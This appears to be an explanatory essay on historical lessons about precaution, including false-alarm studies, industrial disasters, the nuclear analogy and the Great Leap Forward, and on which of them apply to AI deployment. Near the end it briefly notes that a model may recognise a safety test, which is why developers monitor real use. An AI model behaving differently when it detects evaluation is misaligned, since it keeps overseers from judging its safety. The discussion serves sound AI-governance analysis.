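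Maynard (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s resignation as NVIDIA’s CEO reveals a very human vulnerability*, argues that an engineering mindset alone can't easily resolve some risks, including those that come from human behaviour. He calls overlooked dangers "orphan risks", and the danger to installers in the insulation programme was one.

The European Environment Agency's first report, from 2001, covers fourteen hazards. The Agency's *Twelve late lessons* explains that its editors asked each author when the first credible scientific warning appeared and what regulators then did or failed to do. Radiation injuries were recorded by 1896, and a clear warning about CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, came in 1974.

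The European Environment Agency suggests that authorities often act late because the costs of prevention are usually tangible, immediate and clearly allocated, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer, come later and fall on many people. This fits AI companies well. OpenAI could see what its training pauses cost, but nobody can list the incidents they prevented.

Even so, the reports are a limited guide to AI. In every case in the 2001 report, authorities failed to act on a warning, so the cases can't show how often early warnings are right. Many also involve diseases or environmental damage that took decades to appear, while most of the known AI failures were discovered within months. These cases more closely resemble slow effects of AI that nobody has measured yet. United Nations University worries, for example, that people who rely on AI for writing and problem-solving will lose those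 skills. If that is happening, society could depend heavily on AI before the evidence is clear, as it did with asbestos.

### How common are false alarms?

Critics of precaution argue that governments often regulate imaginary dangers. While preparing its 2001 report, the Agency invited industry representatives to submit examples, but it received none it considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner therefore looked for examples themselves for the second report, published in 2013. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* lists 88 alleged false alarms, which they collected by searching the literature and interviewing experts from industry and elsewhere.

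Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", defined as 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases qualified: the American swine flu programme of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight. The swine flu programme vaccinated more than 40 million Americans against an epidemic that never came. The blight had been real in 1970, so the false alarm was presumably the fear that it would return.

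About a third of the 88 claimed false alarms turned out to be real risks, and another third were still unresolved. Most of the rest were alarms that never led to regulation, or cases where critics had defined the risk too narrowly or regulators had traded one risk for another. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They also cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited scientists and politicians to defend products linked to possible hazards, which could explain why people claim so many false alarms.

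Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of this study for calling risks "real" on weak grounds. For example, the earlier version treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proof of cause and effect. Cox argued that such criteria could make false alarms look rare even if they were common.

The unsettled cases alone allow a wide range of answers. If "a third" means about 29 cases, there were 29 real risks, 29 unsettled cases and 4 false alarms.

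- If all the unsettled risks are real, 4 of these 62 cases were false alarms, or about 6 percent.
- If none of them are real, 33 of the 62 were false alarms, or about 53 percent.

This range also depends on the classification of real risks, which Cox disputes. It doesn't measure how often regulators in general raise false alarms, because the 88 cases came from critics who were looking for overreactions.

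The study may be missing the worst examples of waiting too long, which is a more basic limit for anyone deciding how fast to deploy AI. If a government blocks a technology before anyone uses it, evidence that it would have been safe may never appear, so the case can't qualify as a false alarm.

The swine flu case also shows that precaution does not always mean delay. American officials hurried that programme to guard against an epidemic. Similarly, someone who fears AI-assisted cyberattacks might want developers to release defensive tools quickly. Developers would then have to test those tools as thoroughly as tools hurried out for commercial reasons.

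### Comparisons with industrial disasters, nuclear weapons and the Great Leap Forward

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses the 737 MAX as an example of the harm competition can do, and the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters to show that organisations can fail catastrophically even without much commercial pressure. It argues that if experts have accidents with rockets and reactors, whose physics they understand well, they should expect accidents with AI systems, which they understand much less. This is a good reason to expect some accidents, but weaker evidence about how severe they will be. Most industrial accidents are small, and a list of famous disasters leaves out organisations that handled dangerous machinery safely for decades.

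Other researchers compare AI with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI is useful throughout the economy, is hard to detect and comes largely from private companies. Hatz responds that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not very similar, because it supplies concepts, shows which policies are unlikely to work and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

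Several of the works in her review bear directly on haste:

- Ord found that Soviet spies defeated the secrecy of the American bomb project. He concludes that rival AI teams would stay close behind the leader, so a developer can't plan to do its safety research at the last moment.
- Stafford and colleagues modelled technology races and found that spending on safety can increase risk if it encourages companies to deploy immature systems sooner.
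- Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

The Soviet objection applies when leading AI companies call for everyone to slow down, because a laboratory in second place may suspect that the leader wants to keep its lead. These are historical interpretations and models, though, and Hatz included only works that aimed to draw lessons from nuclear history. Researchers who found the comparison unhelpful may never have written about it.

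In 2026 Hanchung Lee compared corporate AI mandates, in which managers order staff to use AI, with China's Great Leap Forward. The comparison is useful because both create an incentive to report good news. An employee whose manager counts AI use has a reason to exaggerate how much it helps, as Chinese officials had a reason to exaggerate harvests. The comparison fails on the scale of harm, since millions of Chinese villagers starved, and on how people can respond. Employees can complain or leave, options the villagers did not have, and a company's accounts eventually show whether its productivity has improved.

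Brianna Rosen, who directs a programme on cyber technology policy at Oxford, doubts that past technological revolutions are a good guide to AI. In Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*, she argues that comparing AI with the printing press or the internet creates a false sense of security, because AI differs in speed, scale and other respects. She objects to reassuring comparisons, but her argument weakens alarming ones too. If history is a poor guide, estimates of AI's risks should become more uncertain in both directions. Greater uncertainty usually makes a small-scale test more valuable, if the test can produce useful evidence. Rosen's argument applies more to predictions about the technology than to lessons about managers, who will probably respond to deadlines and rivals much as they did before.

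### Which lessons transfer

Lessons about incentives apply to AI almost unchanged. Companies that bear only part of the harm will tend to deploy too early, and people who benefit from good results shouldn't run the only tests. Developers should also gather evidence that is easy to obtain, for example by checking for sycophancy or searching their own records. An independent body should have the power to stop a deployment. Huang supports outside auditors, but auditors who can only report faults have much less power than the FAA had over the 737 MAX.

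Several other lessons apply if developers adapt them:

- **Staged release** should increase a model's powers step by step as well as its number of users. The first stage has to come before a developer gives a model tools or internet access, even in the laboratory.
- **Trials before an irreversible step** are possible even for models with public weights. A developer can first offer the model on its own servers, where it can still withdraw it, and publish the weights after enough time for faults to appear.
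- **Safety testing** has to be repeated whenever a model or its tools change. Because a model may recognise a test, developers also need to monitor what it does in real use.
- **Sharing information about faults** works well in computer security. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity*, describe how researchers report a weakness privately and publish it later, so that the company has time to fix it and others can learn from it. With public weights, old copies stay vulnerable after the fix.
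- **Industry self-regulation** needs a different design. Bhardwaj recommends the nuclear industry as a model because AI companies, too, are hostages to one another's mistakes. After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up an institute to inspect their plants, but most of them served separate regions and had few secrets to protect from one another. Rival AI laboratories would need inspectors who don't work for a competitor.

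The numbers from the historical cases do not apply to AI. The cancellation rate for American reactors reflected demand for electricity and the cost of credit in the 1970s, and the effect of deadlines on drug safety is no basis for predicting how many AI releases will go wrong. Denmark's practice of perfecting small machines before building large ones has no close equivalent in AI, because a large model can have abilities that a small one lacks. Years of experience with small models may therefore not reveal how a large one will fail.
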